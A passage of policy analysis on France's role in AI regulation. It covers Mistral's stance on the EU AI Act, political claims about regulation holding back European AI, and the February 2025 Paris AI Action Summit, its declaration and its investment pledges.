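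That autumn, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued more precisely that he accepted rules for products but not for the underlying models, which he compared to a programming language. If a hospital's diagnostic tool had to be safe, he reasoned, its maker would demand a suitable model from suppliers such as Mistral. The French, German and Italian governments supported this position and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of stricter rules. France 24's *EU's AI Act*, a podcast from the end of the negotiations, described France as fighting "to bitter end" to protect its start-ups. In January 2024, L'Opinion's *Régulation contre business* presented the year ahead as a duel between Sam Altman and Thierry Breton, the European commissioner behind the Act.

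The problem with Mensch's argument is that the maker of the diagnostic tool cannot inspect a supplier's training data and may be a much smaller company. If the law puts every duty on the final product, small firms are responsible for faults they cannot see. Mensch's argument is stronger when a model is harmless in most uses and legislators have to guess which uses will matter. The final Act divides responsibility between the supplier and the maker of the final product.

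Horizons (2025), the party of the presidential candidate Édouard Philippe, blames "excessive" regulation for Europe's lag behind the United States and China. The dates don't support blaming the AI Act, since OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years before any part of it applied. Older European laws, or the expectation of new ones, may have done some harm, but the same Horizons text also blames Europe's lack of America's venture capital and network of institutional investors. The Act also covers American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, though a European start-up is still at a disadvantage if most of its customers are in Europe and it has far fewer lawyers than OpenAI.

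In July 2025, Mensch joined the heads of more than forty European companies in requesting a two-year pause in the application of the AI Act. Mistral nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that month, which Meta refused to do.

### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had started the series in November 2023 with a summit on the safety of the most advanced models, and France widened the subject to work, culture, the environment and public-interest AI. The Élysée said it aimed to strengthen international action for AI that serves the general interest. France Inter (2025), which devoted a day of programmes to the summit, said Europe wanted to establish itself as a responsible technological leader against the Americans and Chinese.

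About sixty countries and organisations signed the final declaration, including China, India and the European Union. It called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, for wider access in poorer countries, and for less market concentration. It also covered AI's effects on employment and energy use. The text was not binding and set no limit on any particular system. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the declaration was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

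The investment pledges attracted more attention. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, and Avis d'experts' *EU wants to invest 200 billion* (2025) reported the European Union's plan to mobilise €200 billion. Much of both totals was private money that investors had promised but not yet spent. The newsletter cafetech judged in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that the event had become a vast promotion of France. Similarly, Pillaudin (2025) observed that works made with AI ran on giant screens above the 1,500 guests, but there were few concrete announcements for culture. David Coffey judged the result for France more favourably in *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*.

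Macron's speech did cover the risks AI poses to democracy, as well as the case for investing in French companies. His supporters can also argue that a country with no AI industry has little say in how others build the technology. Horizons argues more bluntly that without digital autonomy, Europeans remain in the hands of their "former allies" or their enemies. But a government competing for data centres also has a reason not to ask awkward questions of the companies that might build them.

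The choice of speakers at a later parliamentary hearing was in keeping with the summit. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* records that deputies heard from a director of Google France, an adviser from the foreign ministry and the summit's organiser, Anne Bouverot. Nobody on the panel came from a safety organisation such as CeSIA.
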